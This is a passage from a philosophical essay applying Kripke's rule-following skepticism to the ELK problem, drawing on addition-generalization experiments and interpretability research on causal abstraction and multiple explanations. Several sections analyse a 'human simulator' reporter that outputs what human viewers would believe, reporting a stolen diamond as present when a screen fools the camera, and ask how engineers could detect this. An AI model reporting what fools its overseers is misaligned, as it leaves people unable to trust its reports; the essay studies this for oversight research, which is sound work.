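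In 2020 the philosopher Jared Warren proposed a way to show that a speaker's dispositions cover sums of very large numbers, without imagining that she has a bigger brain. As Guardo explains the proposal, she has a simple disposition to answer easy sums at once, and a complex disposition to answer "1,091 + 2,906" with "3,997" by adding one column after another. When the numbers are so long that she would die before finishing, Warren credits her with a *composite* disposition, because she is still disposed to carry out the step for any single column, and all the steps together yield the sum.

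Guardo rejects Warren's theory on other grounds but finds this part promising. A skeptic could still ask what links the steps. Someone could link the same steps but discard the result after some distant column and answer 5, and nothing the speaker does in a single column rules this out. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a related objection to Blackburn, who refers to the procedures a speaker is disposed to use. Using a procedure already means following a rule, but the dispositions were supposed to explain what following a rule is.

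### Addition beyond the trained lengths

If a network accepts longer inputs than those it was trained on, people can test the prediction that "it would go on adding". Barman and colleagues gave six small language models further training on addition and then tested them on longer numbers. A typical run used 50,000 training sums and 2,000 test sums for each range of lengths, and an answer counted only if every digit was right. The table shows averages over three training runs, rounded here to one decimal place. "Plain" means ordinary training on text, and the other methods are attempts to improve on it.

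| Model | Most digits in training | Method | Correct at trained lengths | Correct with 1–2 more digits | Correct with 3–4 more digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 | Plain | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 small | 6 | Column decoder | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
| OPT-125M | 6 | Plain | 36.4% | 0% | 0% |
| OPT-125M | 6 | Column decoder | 100% | 59.0% | 1.5% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 | Plain | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
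| SmolLM-135M | 6 | Column decoder | 99.3% | 59.3% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | Plain | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | Auxiliary training | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | Plain | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | Auxiliary training | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | Abacus positions | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 | Plain | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 | Auxiliary training | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

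The collapse after plain training is clearest for SmolLM, Llama and Lucie, which answered more than 94 percent of problems correctly at the lengths used in training and almost none with three or four more digits. GPT-2 and OPT had not learned to add reliably in the first place.

The paper mentions six remedies without numbering them. Three of those in its appendices concern addition:

- The column decoder takes numbers out of the text. A separate part of the network encodes them, and another part produces the answer digit by digit, starting with the units.
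- Auxiliary training leaves the numbers in the text but adds numerical information to them. It also trains the network to represent such things as the carries and the length of the answer.
- Abacus positions tell the network which column each digit belongs to, but not how to add or carry.

Auxiliary training changed the network's internal representations more than its ability to add longer numbers. After auxiliary training, a simple statistical readout of Llama's internal state correctly identified the last digit of the sum 84.8 percent of the time for numbers below 1,000, compared with 12.7 percent after plain training and 10 percent by chance. The same model still failed on almost every sum with three or four extra digits.

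Barman and colleagues tested the other three remedies on a different task, judging whether every number in a sequence is positive. A correct procedure is to assume the answer is yes, read from left to right, and switch to no at the first negative number. Stating this procedure in the prompt helped Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with short and medium sequences, but its accuracy still collapsed on longer ones. They also trained small networks from scratch on sequences of up to 40 numbers and tested them on sequences of up to 100. Networks that learned to write a running verdict after each number stayed accurate on longer sequences, but eventually failed too. The last remedy changed how the network scores the relevance of earlier parts of its input, to keep more information from long sequences, but it did not prevent the collapse either.

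Larger models then received an explicit rule for addition in the prompt, with instructions to write out every step. Qwen3-32B gave the correct sum for 90 percent of five-digit problems and 39 percent of 35-digit problems, while Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82 percent to zero. When the researchers checked Qwen's steps one at a time, it had moved on to the next column correctly in more than 99.9 percent of them, but its carry was right in only 49.4 percent, about as often as a constant guess would be. Many of its sums were correct anyway. For 55,900 + 40,560 it answered 96,460, which is right, although the steps it had written down led to 100,000. (How it arrived at the right answer is a question about its internal procedures.)

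Warren's speaker has a composite disposition to give the sum of numbers too long for her to finish adding, because she would take each step correctly. Qwen's written steps are unreliable, so combining them would not give it a disposition to add very long numbers, however well it adds short ones.

The results also show how dispositions can decide between functions. After plain training on numbers of up to 20 digits, Qwen3-0.6B still gives an output for 21-digit numbers, but in the tests that output was never the sum, so the function it computes on those inputs is not addition. Abacus positions, which give the model information about columns, raised accuracy with three or four extra digits from zero to 34.2 percent. This fits the point that something besides the data selects the function.

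Barman and colleagues caution that longer numbers are harder to represent as well as to add, and that their tests do not fully separate the two difficulties. They also expect that stronger aids or tool use could extend the range further. The largest model they trained on addition has about 7 billion weights, and they turned off the Qwen models' extended reasoning in the tests that supplied a rule. The collapse is therefore good evidence about these models under these conditions, but much weaker evidence about what networks in general can learn.

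### "How do you know?"

The same paper rejects the dispositional answer with what it calls a familiar regress argument. How does anyone know that she has a disposition for plus rather than quus? And if a network has done well on a sample, what justifies assuming that the cases outside the sample are like those in it?

As worded, these questions are about knowledge. An electrical fuse that nobody will ever test still has a disposition to blow at a certain current. Likewise, there may be a fact about what the reporter would output during a successful theft even if its owners do not know it. Kripke's skeptic does not rely on this kind of ignorance, because he lets the speaker cite any fact about herself.

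Barman and colleagues also compare the disposition to the objective function, the formula that scores a network's outputs during training. But the dispositions in question belong to the finished weights, which can differ between networks trained with the same objective. Doubts about how far the objective extends therefore don't show that the finished network lacks a definite output.

They conclude that dispositions give no reason to believe that those dispositions extend "in the right way" beyond the domain that formed them. If the right way is the way addition continues, the complaint is no longer only about knowledge, because it assumes a standard by which some continuations are right. Kripke's normativity objection is about where that standard comes from. Some philosophers, including Guardo (2020) in *Two Epistemological Arguments against Two Semantic Dispositionalisms*, read even that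 objection as a point about knowledge. Guardo thinks it works better against a theory of what goes on in a speaker's mind than against a theory of what words mean.

### Error

Suppose a speaker always forgets to carry and answers "19 + 19" with "28". We would say that she means addition but adds badly. But if her dispositions fix what she means, she means a strange function that gives 28 for these numbers, and her answer is correct. Boghossian describes a person who calls horses "horse" but, on a dark enough night, would also call a horsey-looking cow "horse". If the word stands for whatever she is disposed to apply it to, it stands for horses or cows, and she would be right about the cow.

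The human simulator is in the same position as this person. If its dispositions determine what its output means, then 1 means "the diamond is in the room or there is an undetected screen", and the reporter has never been wrong. As Boghossian points out, a theory that equates correct use with what the speaker is disposed to say makes error impossible.

Real reporters may not match either candidate exactly. Take an invented reporter that matches the truth in 97 of 100 new cases and human belief in 90. Suppose the truth and human belief differ in 13 of them, and that the reporter agrees with the truth in ten of the 13 and with human belief in three. In the other 87 cases it matches both. Three descriptions are available:

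| Function attributed to the reporter | Outputs that fit | Outputs to explain as errors |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 97 | 3 |
| Human belief | 90 | 10 |
| The reporter's own list of outputs | 100 | 0 |

As a matter of computation, the reporter has learned the function in the last row, which is neither of the functions its owners had in mind. Anyone who calls the three misses errors has assumed that the reporter is trying to match the truth. Choosing the description with fewer errors does not avoid this assumption, because the reporter's own list has no errors.

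The totals also don't show what kind of errors the reporter makes, which the owners need to know. They would be the same if the truth and human belief differed in only seven cases, and the reporter matched the truth in all seven but was wrong in three cases where the two agree. Those three misses might be scattered faults. In the version with 13 disagreements, all three misses are cases in which people would be fooled and the reporter repeats their mistake. The owners can tell which is happening by checking individual outputs, without deciding what the reporter means.

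A dispositional theory of meaning can allow for error only if it counts some dispositions as fixing meaning and excludes others. According to Boghossian, the theory must pick out a speaker's dispositions to apply a word correctly, and it must describe them without using the notion of meaning or anything that depends on it.

Warren's theory is a recent attempt. It counts a speaker's disposition to give an answer only if it passes three tests:

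- It is *general*: she would give the answer in the overwhelming majority of situations of the relevant kind.
- It is *stable*: if she checked again and again, the proportion of other answers would approach zero.
- It holds in *normal* situations, in which nothing inside or outside her interferes with her thinking.

If a speaker forgets to carry the 1 in the seventeenth column of a sum, she has made a mistake in adding, because in normal situations she has a general and stable disposition to carry it.

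These tests suit people, whose slips tend to vary, better than they suit a fixed network. Suppose the reporter is deterministic and outputs 1 for a certain theft. It will output 1 every time it is run on that case, so the answer is general and stable, and if the hardware is working properly, nothing interferes. The three misses then pass all of Warren's tests, so they do not count as errors.

Perhaps a theft is not a normal situation for the reporter. According to Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, Warren explains interference in terms of the conditions in which a speaker's cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed. For the reporter in the two-bit vault, the nearest equivalent is the training data, where S is always 0. D and "D or S" agree in those states, so the reporter's normal dispositions would not decide between the two functions.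 If thefts do count as normal, the reporter's misses are correct.

Berg raises a different difficulty for stability. A deviant rule could require the quus answer on every prime-numbered attempt at a problem (the second, third, fifth and so on) and the sum on all other attempts. A speaker who always gives the sum breaks this rule only on the prime-numbered attempts. Primes make up 25 percent of the first 100 numbers and about 8 percent of the first million, and their share keeps falling toward zero. Her answers therefore count as stable for the deviant rule as well as for addition. A fixed network without memory could not compute the deviant rule unless someone told it the number of the attempt, so its dispositions do exclude that rule, but only as a description of what it computes. A skeptic could still maintain that the network means the deviant rule and gets the prime-numbered attempts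 wrong.

Berg also reports Boghossian's argument that background beliefs can interfere with almost any judgment. Someone with a false belief about what cows look like may see a horse in broad daylight, think about it calmly, and call it a cow every time. The predictor's false model of the room would have the same effect on a reporter. Warren admits that some errors may survive his tests. Berg thinks this admission defeats Warren's account, because an answer that passes every test can be an error only by a standard that does not come from the speaker's dispositions.

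Guardo's own criticism, which he calls the Privilege Argument, starts from a speaker who would answer "125" when sober and "5" under the influence of a drug. She has both dispositions, and Guardo asks why only her sober answers should determine what she means. The question arises even if those answers all match addition, so his criticism does not depend on finding an error that the tests miss. He considers three replies to the argument.

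The most obvious reason for choosing the sober dispositions, that they produce correct answers, is circular. The answers are correct only if "+" means addition, which the choice of dispositions was supposed to establish.

Another proposal is that the sober answers are the ones she would give in ideal conditions. If those conditions include a larger brain, they no longer describe a disposition she actually has. If they include only a long life and unlimited paper and pencils, some people will still make mistakes they can never correct. Choosing whichever idealization yields addition would again assume that "+" means addition.

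The last answer appeals to standard conditions, the ones in which people usually speak. In those conditions nobody answers sums of huge numbers, and people get some very large sums wrong. Warren's composite dispositions might supply the missing answers, but the theorist would still have to answer Guardo's question of why those dispositions count and others don't.

A reporter also has competing dispositions. It might output 0 when someone asks "Is the diamond in the room?" and 1 when someone asks "Has the diamond stayed where it was?" It might give different answers if the computer rounded its numbers more coarsely. The computation question does not require choosing among these dispositions, because a complete list of inputs and outputs would include them all. Saying what the reporter means by its answers does require choosing, so anyone who wants to do that has to answer Guardo.

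### Normativity

Kripke's best-known objection starts from his claim that meaning is normative. A complete list of a speaker's dispositions would describe what she will say, including the sums she will get wrong when tired, but not what she should say.

How serious the objection is depends on what "should" means. Boghossian takes it to mean only that words have conditions of correct use. Anandi Hattiangadi rejects the stronger claim that meaning creates obligations regardless of what the speaker wants. In Berg's summary of her view, meaning sets a standard for use but does not by itself require anyone to meet it. Similarly, the rules of chess determine which moves are legal without giving someone who isn't playing a reason to make them.

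Rejecting the obligations removes one objection to the dispositional theory, but its defenders must still explain where the standard comes from. Hattiangadi does not support the theory, and Guardo developed the Privilege Argument from remarks he credits to her and Boghossian. His argument needs only the weaker "should", meaning what a person ought to answer if she cares about mathematical truth.

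Defenders of the theory, which Paul Horwich has developed systematically, could try to explain the norms in a later step, and Guardo discusses a suggestion of this kind. People ought not to put their hands in boiling water because of its temperature, what heat does to skin, and how people feel about burns. Nobody objects that temperature is only molecular motion and contains no "ought". Similarly, dispositions might explain why "+" refers to addition, and that reference, together with an interest in true answers, might then explain why people ought to say "125".

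Guardo replies that the comparison fails because reference is already a matter of correctness. On this view, for a word to refer to red things is for it to apply correctly to red things and to nothing else, so the theory has to explain correctness at the first step. This reply is persuasive if reference consists in correct use, but it would not persuade a defender of the theory who thinks reference is a causal or behavioral relation that people then use as a standard.

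Berg gives an example in which the speaker herself accepts a standard that her dispositions do not meet. Someone who cannot tell elms from beeches calls both of them "elm". She would agree that they are different trees and that only one of them is an elm, so it seems wrong to say that by "elm" she means "elm or beech". One could add that she is disposed to defer to people who know trees, but Berg objects that the standard would then come from outside her. (Whether designers, users or a community can set such a standard for a reporter is a separate matter.)

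The owners of the SmartVault already have their own standard for what the reporter ought to output. If they could learn that the reporter would output 1 during a particular theft, when it *ought* to output 0, that information would still be useful because it would give them a reason not to rely on the reporter.

A dispositional theory can also give up the idea of correctness. *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* accepts the skeptic's conclusion that no criteria of correctness govern the use of words, but denies that this makes communication impossible. It treats meaning as agreement between people's dispositions or, for a speaker on her own, as the stability of her dispositions. A fixed reporter that always gives the same output for the same input would be completely stable, but this doesn't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, since both would repeat their answers about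 a theft equally reliably.

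## Whether the weights implement one procedure rather than another

Many different procedures can produce the same list of outputs. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes a toy language that the philosopher Gareth Evans used to make this point. It has ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences. One speaker might know what each of the 20 words means and work out every sentence from them, while another might have learned the meaning of each sentence separately. Both would understand the same sentences. Some philosophers, including W. V. O. Quine, doubted that evidence could show which system a speaker has. Evans thought one could find out by looking for the word-by-word structure in her internal states or, more practically, by teaching her a new name in one sentence and seeing whether she understands it in others.

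Engineers can read every number inside a network, so its weights might show how a reporter arrives at its answers as well as what the answers are. This assumes there is a fact about which procedure a physical system carries out, and Kripke gave reasons to doubt that there is.

### Three circuits for one vault

In the two-bit vault, let V be 1 if the predicted video shows a diamond. V is then 1 whenever D or S is 1. Suppose the predictor's internal state holds V as well as D and S. Here are three circuits that a reporter might contain:

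- The *copier* reads D and outputs it.
- The *simulator* reads V, consults a model of the viewer and outputs her belief.
- The *checker* works out the viewer's belief in the same way but also reads D, and outputs 1 only if both are 1.

The copier is a direct translator, and the simulator is a human simulator. The checker computes the same function as the copier in all four states of the vault, but it uses a model of the viewer.

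| D | V | When this combination arises | Copier | Simulator | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Empty room, no screen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Diamond in the room, with or without a screen | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Successful theft | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Never, unless someone changes the numbers | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three circuits give the same answers in training, where V always equals D. Engineers who can change numbers inside the network can tell the circuits apart without waiting for a theft. If they run the network on an empty room and overwrite V with 1, leaving D alone, the simulator's answer changes to 1 while the other two circuits still output 0. If they overwrite V with 0 when the diamond is in the room, the copier and the checker give different answers, which no ordinary run of the vault could make them do.

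That difference would matter if the vault changed. If someone threw a cloth over the camera, V would be 0 and the checker would report the diamond missing even though it was still there. We can work this out from the wiring but not from a list of outputs for the present vault.

The test works only if the engineers know which number is V. In a real predictor, tracing backward from the output, which is the predicted video, would help them find V. Finding D would be much harder, and if they could find it, they could read it themselves and would not need a reporter.

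The essay *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* treats this difference in wiring as the whole point of the ELK problem. It describes the human simulator as one example of a reporter that reasons from the predictor's inputs instead of looking up what the predictor has worked out. Such a reporter need not be trying to look good to people. It has learned to answer questions that people can answer, and its training didn't teach it to answer harder ones. The essay concludes that developers should aim for a reporter with the right structure rather than the right objective. This fits the simulator circuit, which has no goals. But the owners care about structure because it is evidence about outputs. The checker contains a complete model of the viewer but is still right about every theft in the two-bit vault.

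### Kripke on machines

A speaker might tell the skeptic that she means addition because she works like a machine that adds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the candidate facts that Kripke considers and rejects. Kripke says "machine" can mean a program or a physical device, and argues that neither establishes that she means addition.

A program, as an abstract object, determines an output for every input, however large, and cannot break down. But a person can possess only a copy of the program written in symbols, and the skeptic can reinterpret those symbols just as he reinterpreted "count". The same is true of a file of weights. It is a long list of numbers that determines a function only together with conventions about which number belongs to which connection and what the network does with it.

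A physical device is finite, so, like a speaker's dispositions, it doesn't cover very large numbers. It can also break. Suppose a calculator with a damaged chip displays 5 for 68 + 57. Its owner says it has malfunctioned, but on Kripke's view this depends on what the designer intended. Someone who built an identical device to demonstrate quus would say it was working, and would call it broken if it displayed 125. The owner can't use the calculator to establish that she means addition by "+", because she has to know what somebody meant before she can decide which of its outputs to disregard.

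The argument applies to minds as well as calculators. According to Feser (2012, *Kripke contra computationalism*), Kripke hinted in a footnote at a case against the view that the mind is software running on the brain, and he developed it in unpublished lectures. Burgess (2016, *Kripke on Functionalism*) sets out Kripke's views from the transcript of a lecture Kripke gave in 1984. Kripke argues against functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do and often compares them to the states of a computing machine. If no physical fact makes a brain run one program rather than another, functionalists who identify thinking with running a certain program have no physical fact to appeal to.

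Jeff Buechner's *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* defends Kripke's argument. Buechner starts from what many people consider functionalism's strongest point, that a physical computer embodies the diagram of an abstract automaton (an imaginary machine defined by a list of states and rules for moving between them). Real computers embody such diagrams imperfectly because they break down, and we can tell that a computer has broken down only by assuming which function it computes. To derive the function from the computer's behavior, we would first have to set the breakdowns aside, which we can't do without already assuming the function.

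Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, describes the difficulty as the lack of a noncircular way to maintain that a physical system computes any particular function with infinitely many inputs. He thinks the usual account of what it is for a physical system to compute a function can avoid the circle, and that a "very minor and natural elaboration" of it is enough to save both computational explanations and functionalism.

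An engineer could avoid the circle by describing the working conditions in physical terms: a chip computes whatever function its outputs would follow if the voltage and temperature stayed within certain limits and no part wore out. This description does not mention addition. A defender of Kripke could ask why those limits count and others don't, since a designer might have wanted the chip to run hot. Guardo put a similar question to Warren about privileged dispositions.

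The question has less force for a trained reporter. Suppose a stray particle flips one bit in the computer's memory and changes a weight. The engineers can find the altered number by comparing the memory with the stored file, without knowing anything about diamonds. They choose to treat the file as the standard, but if they chose otherwise, there would still be a fact about what the altered network outputs, and they could test that network instead.

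Kripke's argument is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use the hardware to show that the reporter has made a mistake. When a human simulator outputs 1 during a theft, every component may be working as its manufacturer intended. The output is not a malfunction of the computer, so the standard that makes it wrong must come from something other than the hardware.

In Kripke's example, the calculator's designer had a wiring diagram in mind and could consult it to say how the device was supposed to reach its answers. The reporter has no such diagram, because an automatic training procedure found its weights. The SmartVault's owners intended the reporter's answers to be true, but we can't infer from that intention which of the three circuits the reporter contains.

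### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton. If he is right, asking which procedure a network carries out is pointless, because it carries out all of them.

A rock warming in the sun illustrates the reasoning. Its physical state keeps changing, so it is in four different states, r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄, at nine, ten, eleven and twelve o'clock. An automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, goes through the sequence A, B, A, B. If r₁ and r₃ count as A, and r₂ and r₄ count as B, the rock has gone through the same sequence. Someone could also pair the rock's four states with the four states of the vault and label each with the value of D. Under that labeling the rock has computed D, and under another it has computed "D or S".

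Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that Putnam's argument fails because a mapping between a physical system and an automaton has to hold for what would have happened as well as for what did happen. The automaton's rules cover every transition, including what follows if it starts in B instead of A, while the labels on the rock cover only what happened on one morning. If the diamond had been stolen at ten o'clock, the rock would have gone on warming in the same way, so it was not computing anything about the diamond.

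A reporter passes this test easily, because changing the predictor's state can change the reporter's output. Chalmers agrees with Putnam that philosophers needed a better account of implementation, and he offers one based on automata whose states have several parts. Each part must correspond to a separate part of the physical system. On this account, a system must meet a strong constraint to implement a given automaton, and labeling a rock's states is not enough to meet it.

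### Algorithms that researchers find in networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm a trained network uses. They face a practical form of Putnam's problem because they have to match the steps of an algorithm to patterns among thousands or billions of numbers. *Causal Abstraction (2023)* warns against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings. It proposes a common framework in which an algorithm explains a network if changes to the algorithm's steps match changes inside the network.

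A standard test is the interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on one input, replace part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input, and let the network finish. They make the corresponding replacement in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the two outputs agree. Overwriting V in the vault was a simple version of this test.

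The relevant part of the state may not be a single number. Researchers therefore often recode a layer's numbers first, make the replacement in the recoded version, and then reverse the recoding. Most have used linear recodings, which amount roughly to rotating the axes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the recoding can be as complicated as one likes, provided it is reversible. They prove a theorem that rests on five assumptions:

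- The possible inputs can be numbered, even if there are infinitely many.
- No layer of the network loses information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible output would follow from some setting of that layer's numbers.
- The network has enough room to match the algorithm's steps, in order, to parts of its own computation.
- The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, any algorithm for the task passes every interchange test under some recoding. The algorithm and the network must have the same outputs, according to a footnote. If the recoding is unrestricted, a copier network large enough to meet the assumptions could therefore pass the tests for a checker. It could not pass the tests for a simulator if the inputs included thefts, because a copier and a simulator would then give different outputs. But if the researchers used only training inputs, where V equals D, all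 three algorithms would pass.

The theorem proves only that such a recoding exists. Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting, because it requires perfect information about the network and the internal states involved. They also tried to learn recodings from data. One task was to decide, given two pairs of items, whether both pairs match or neither does. With linear recodings, a trained network's accuracy on the interchange test fell sharply in its third layer for two candidate algorithms, which suggested that the relevant information was easier to find in earlier layers. With a powerful nonlinear recoding, the difference between layers disappeared. For one algorithm, the nonlinear recoding also reached more than 80 percent accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

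The other task used the Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million weights. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm records the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose between them. Only the two largest models learned the task, but nonlinear recodings matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialized models of every size. The largest model began to do the task only around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer recoding gave nearly perfect results throughout the model's training. Accuracy with a linear recoding followed the model's improvement more closely.

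When a network with random weights passes the test, the success must come largely from the recoding. The recoding can contain the computation researchers were looking for in the network, much as the labels on the rock contained the values of D. Unlike those labels, the recoding has passed a counterfactual test, in which the researchers changed the network's internal state and checked what followed. Chalmers could still object that the recoding mixes all the numbers in a layer before dividing them into parts, so the parts it matches to the algorithm need not be separate parts of the network. He could also object that the theorem covers only replacements with values that some input would produce, not every possible change.

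Sutter and colleagues report a more practical check. They trained a recoding on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with other names. Researchers can use such failures to reject a recoding that has memorized its training cases. They could also allow only linear recodings, but this assumes that the network stores its information linearly. Whether simplicity can justify the restriction is a further question. Sutter and colleagues say they are inclined to favor linear recodings but cannot give an argument for this intuition.

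Even with much tighter limits, a network can have many explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could count the candidates. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and a single output. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways:

- Starting from the network, they looked for subnetworks that compute XOR by themselves, then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate such as AND or OR. They found 85 such subnetworks, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each.
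- Starting from the algorithm, they took two ways of building XOR out of simpler gates and looked for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

The subnetworks alone gave 45,543 explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from the network, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from an algorithm. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of a subnetwork. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

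Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, so the total is not a count of different algorithms. But they searched only part of the space in the larger networks, so some of the counts are lower bounds. Their networks are also tiny compared with a language model. They found 3,209 valid subnetworks in the last layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, but this doesn't show that models trained on vast and varied data also contain many valid subnetworks.

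The surplus of explanations differs from the underdetermination that the SmartVault's owners began with, because more data would not necessarily remove it. Méloux and colleagues already had every weight and every possible combination of the two bits. In this respect they were like Kripke's speaker, who has access to all the facts about herself. Some fact may still distinguish the explanations, since a stricter test might reject most of them. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states, including those of the parts that the explanation leaves out.

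Several explanations might also be true at once. Méloux and colleagues cite Lagrange's and Hamilton's equations of motion as rival formulations that make identical predictions. A network might similarly contain two subnetworks that could each do the job. There would then be no single procedure to find in the weights, although every number in the computation would still be definite. The important question for the owners is whether the reporter's answer follows the diamond or the video when the two disagree, which is narrower than asking which procedure is the real one. In the two-bit vault, the answer to the owners' question is satisfactory for both the copier and the checker.

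### When a model counts as knowing something

The ELK problem assumes that the predictor knows where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues do not define knowledge formally, but they list features that would together be strong evidence that a model knew a better answer than the one it gave. Applied to the vault, these are:

- The question is unambiguously about something in the world, the diamond, and people roughly understand how it affects what they observe.
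- The answer the model gave is very different from the better one.
- The model understands how people use the relevant words and would answer correctly where people can judge the answer.
- Where the diamond is makes a difference to which predictions score well.
- Some feature of the model's computation correlates robustly with the diamond's location, and this correlation causes the model to achieve a lower loss.
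- In the case at hand, the same feature gives the model's prediction a much lower loss than it would have if the diamond were where the wrong answer places it.

The loss here is the predictor's, not the reporter's. The predictor has to make better forecasts because of the feature, so a feature that only correlates with the diamond's location is not enough.

The two-bit vault satisfies most of this list but fails the last item. D helps the predictor when there is no screen, because it then determines what the camera shows. During a successful theft, though, the screen shows a diamond whether or not there is one behind it, so knowing that the diamond is gone does not change the predictor's forecast or lower its loss. If the screen ripped an hour later and the predictor had to forecast the later footage too, D would affect the forecast, although a viewer who saw only the first hour would still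 be fooled. The original example shows that a perfect and permanent deception can remove the evidence that Christiano and colleagues mainly rely on. It does not show that the predictor is ignorant, because they do not claim that their criteria are necessary for knowledge.

Their criteria deal well with Putnam's rock. Someone can label the rock's states to match the diamond's location, but the match does not make the rock better at predicting anything. The criteria also avoid much of Buechner's circle. A formula computes the loss during training, and engineers can remove a feature and measure whether the loss rises without first deciding what the feature means or which outputs are malfunctions.

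The results on recoding raise a problem for the word "feature." If no layer loses information about the input, then for any fact that the input determines, some sufficiently complicated function of the layer's numbers will match it perfectly. Correlation alone therefore shows little, and the claim that the feature lowers the loss matters more. To test that claim, engineers must change the feature and leave everything else alone, which again requires deciding how to divide the network's state into parts. "Robustly" also needs a range of cases. Over the training states, a feature that correlates with D correlates equally well with V, so the range must include some cases in which the diamond and the video differ.

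Kripke's skeptic could still propose a rival like quus, a condition that matches the diamond's presence except in some situation that will never arise. A feature that tracks the diamond in every actual case also tracks this condition and lowers the loss just as much. Christiano and colleagues exclude such rivals at the start by requiring that the question be unambiguously about the diamond. This requirement assumes that people's words have definite meanings, which the skeptic disputes. Christiano and colleagues leave the final decision about what a model knows to human judgment.

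Christiano and colleagues also hoped to tell the two reporters apart by examining a network's internal workings. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven, and both reporters will usually give answers that fit this expectation, but for different reasons. The predictor might have one neuron for the diamond's presence at ten minutes and another for its presence at eleven, with a strong connection between them, and the direct translator would report both. The human simulator's answers fit because it searches for a story that a person would find consistent with the video. A training procedure that could recognize these reasons might reward consistency that comes from the predictor but not consistency the reporter creates.

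In 2021 this approach probably excited them most, but they admitted that they could not say what a "reason" is or how best to use one. They tentatively suggested that a reason is a way to verify that the answers are consistent with each other without running the whole network on many inputs. Anyone who develops the idea will need a rule for choosing among explanations that pass the same tests, since an XOR network with six hidden neurons had tens of thousands of such explanations.

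## Whether designers, users or a community set the standard of correctness

A human simulator's answer during a theft is wrong only by a standard that comes from outside the network. That standard might come from the designers, the formula they used in training, the people who rely on the answers, or everyone who speaks the language of the answers. Any of these could make an output wrong without showing which function the reporter has learned. For example, a thermometer that reads two degrees high is wrong by its maker's standard, but no one can predict tomorrow's reading from that standard alone.

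### The designers' intention

The designers want the reporter to output 1 exactly when the diamond is in the room. By that standard the direct translator is right during a theft and the human simulator is wrong. A skeptic will ask what made this their intention, since they never considered most thefts one by one. The skeptic can say that a diamond is in the *quoom* if it is in the room, or if a thief has removed it by a method the designers never thought of and the camera still shows it. In every case the designers did think of, the diamond is in the quoom exactly when it is in the room. If they intended reports about the quoom, the human simulator gives the intended answer whenever a thief uses a new method.

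The designers could reply that they once had the general thought that "in the room" means nothing that depends on what a camera shows. Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, considers a similar thought about color. A speaker remembers telling herself that "green" did not stand for any concept that a thing could keep satisfying after some date only by changing color. This seems to exclude grue. Wright agrees that only a general thought could help her, because a remembered image or example adds one more case to a finite stock. But the skeptic can reinterpret the words in the thought, as he did with "count" and "same color", and can also reinterpret the designers' word "camera". Wright adds that it is largely luck whether a speaker ever had such a thought, though she takes herself to know what she meant either way.

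This reply may seem to assume that people think in an inner language whose expressions need interpreting. Boghossian holds that the skeptic needs only a weaker, though still debatable, premise about thought. He also points out that nobody can intend an expression to have a certain meaning without some way of identifying it apart from that meaning, and that people cannot identify the expressions of an inner language in this way. The same requirement applies to networks. The designers can point to the reporter's output and intend 1 to mean that the diamond is in the room, but they cannot intend a meaning for the predictor's variable D until they have found it among the other numbers.

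If the skeptic is wrong about the designers, their intention to build a truthful reporter can cover thefts that nobody has imagined. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Wright's example of intending to prosecute anyone who trespasses on his land. That intention applies to any number of people and occasions, which Wright does not find mysterious because intentions are ordinarily general. The designers' intention would be general in the same way.

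Users may have a different standard. Suppose the designers count a diamond in a locked drawer as "in the room", while an insurer who uses the reporter takes "in the room" to mean on display there. An answer of 1 could then be right by the designers' standard and wrong by hers. Both standards are definite, but hers seems better for judging an answer to her question, since she will act on it.

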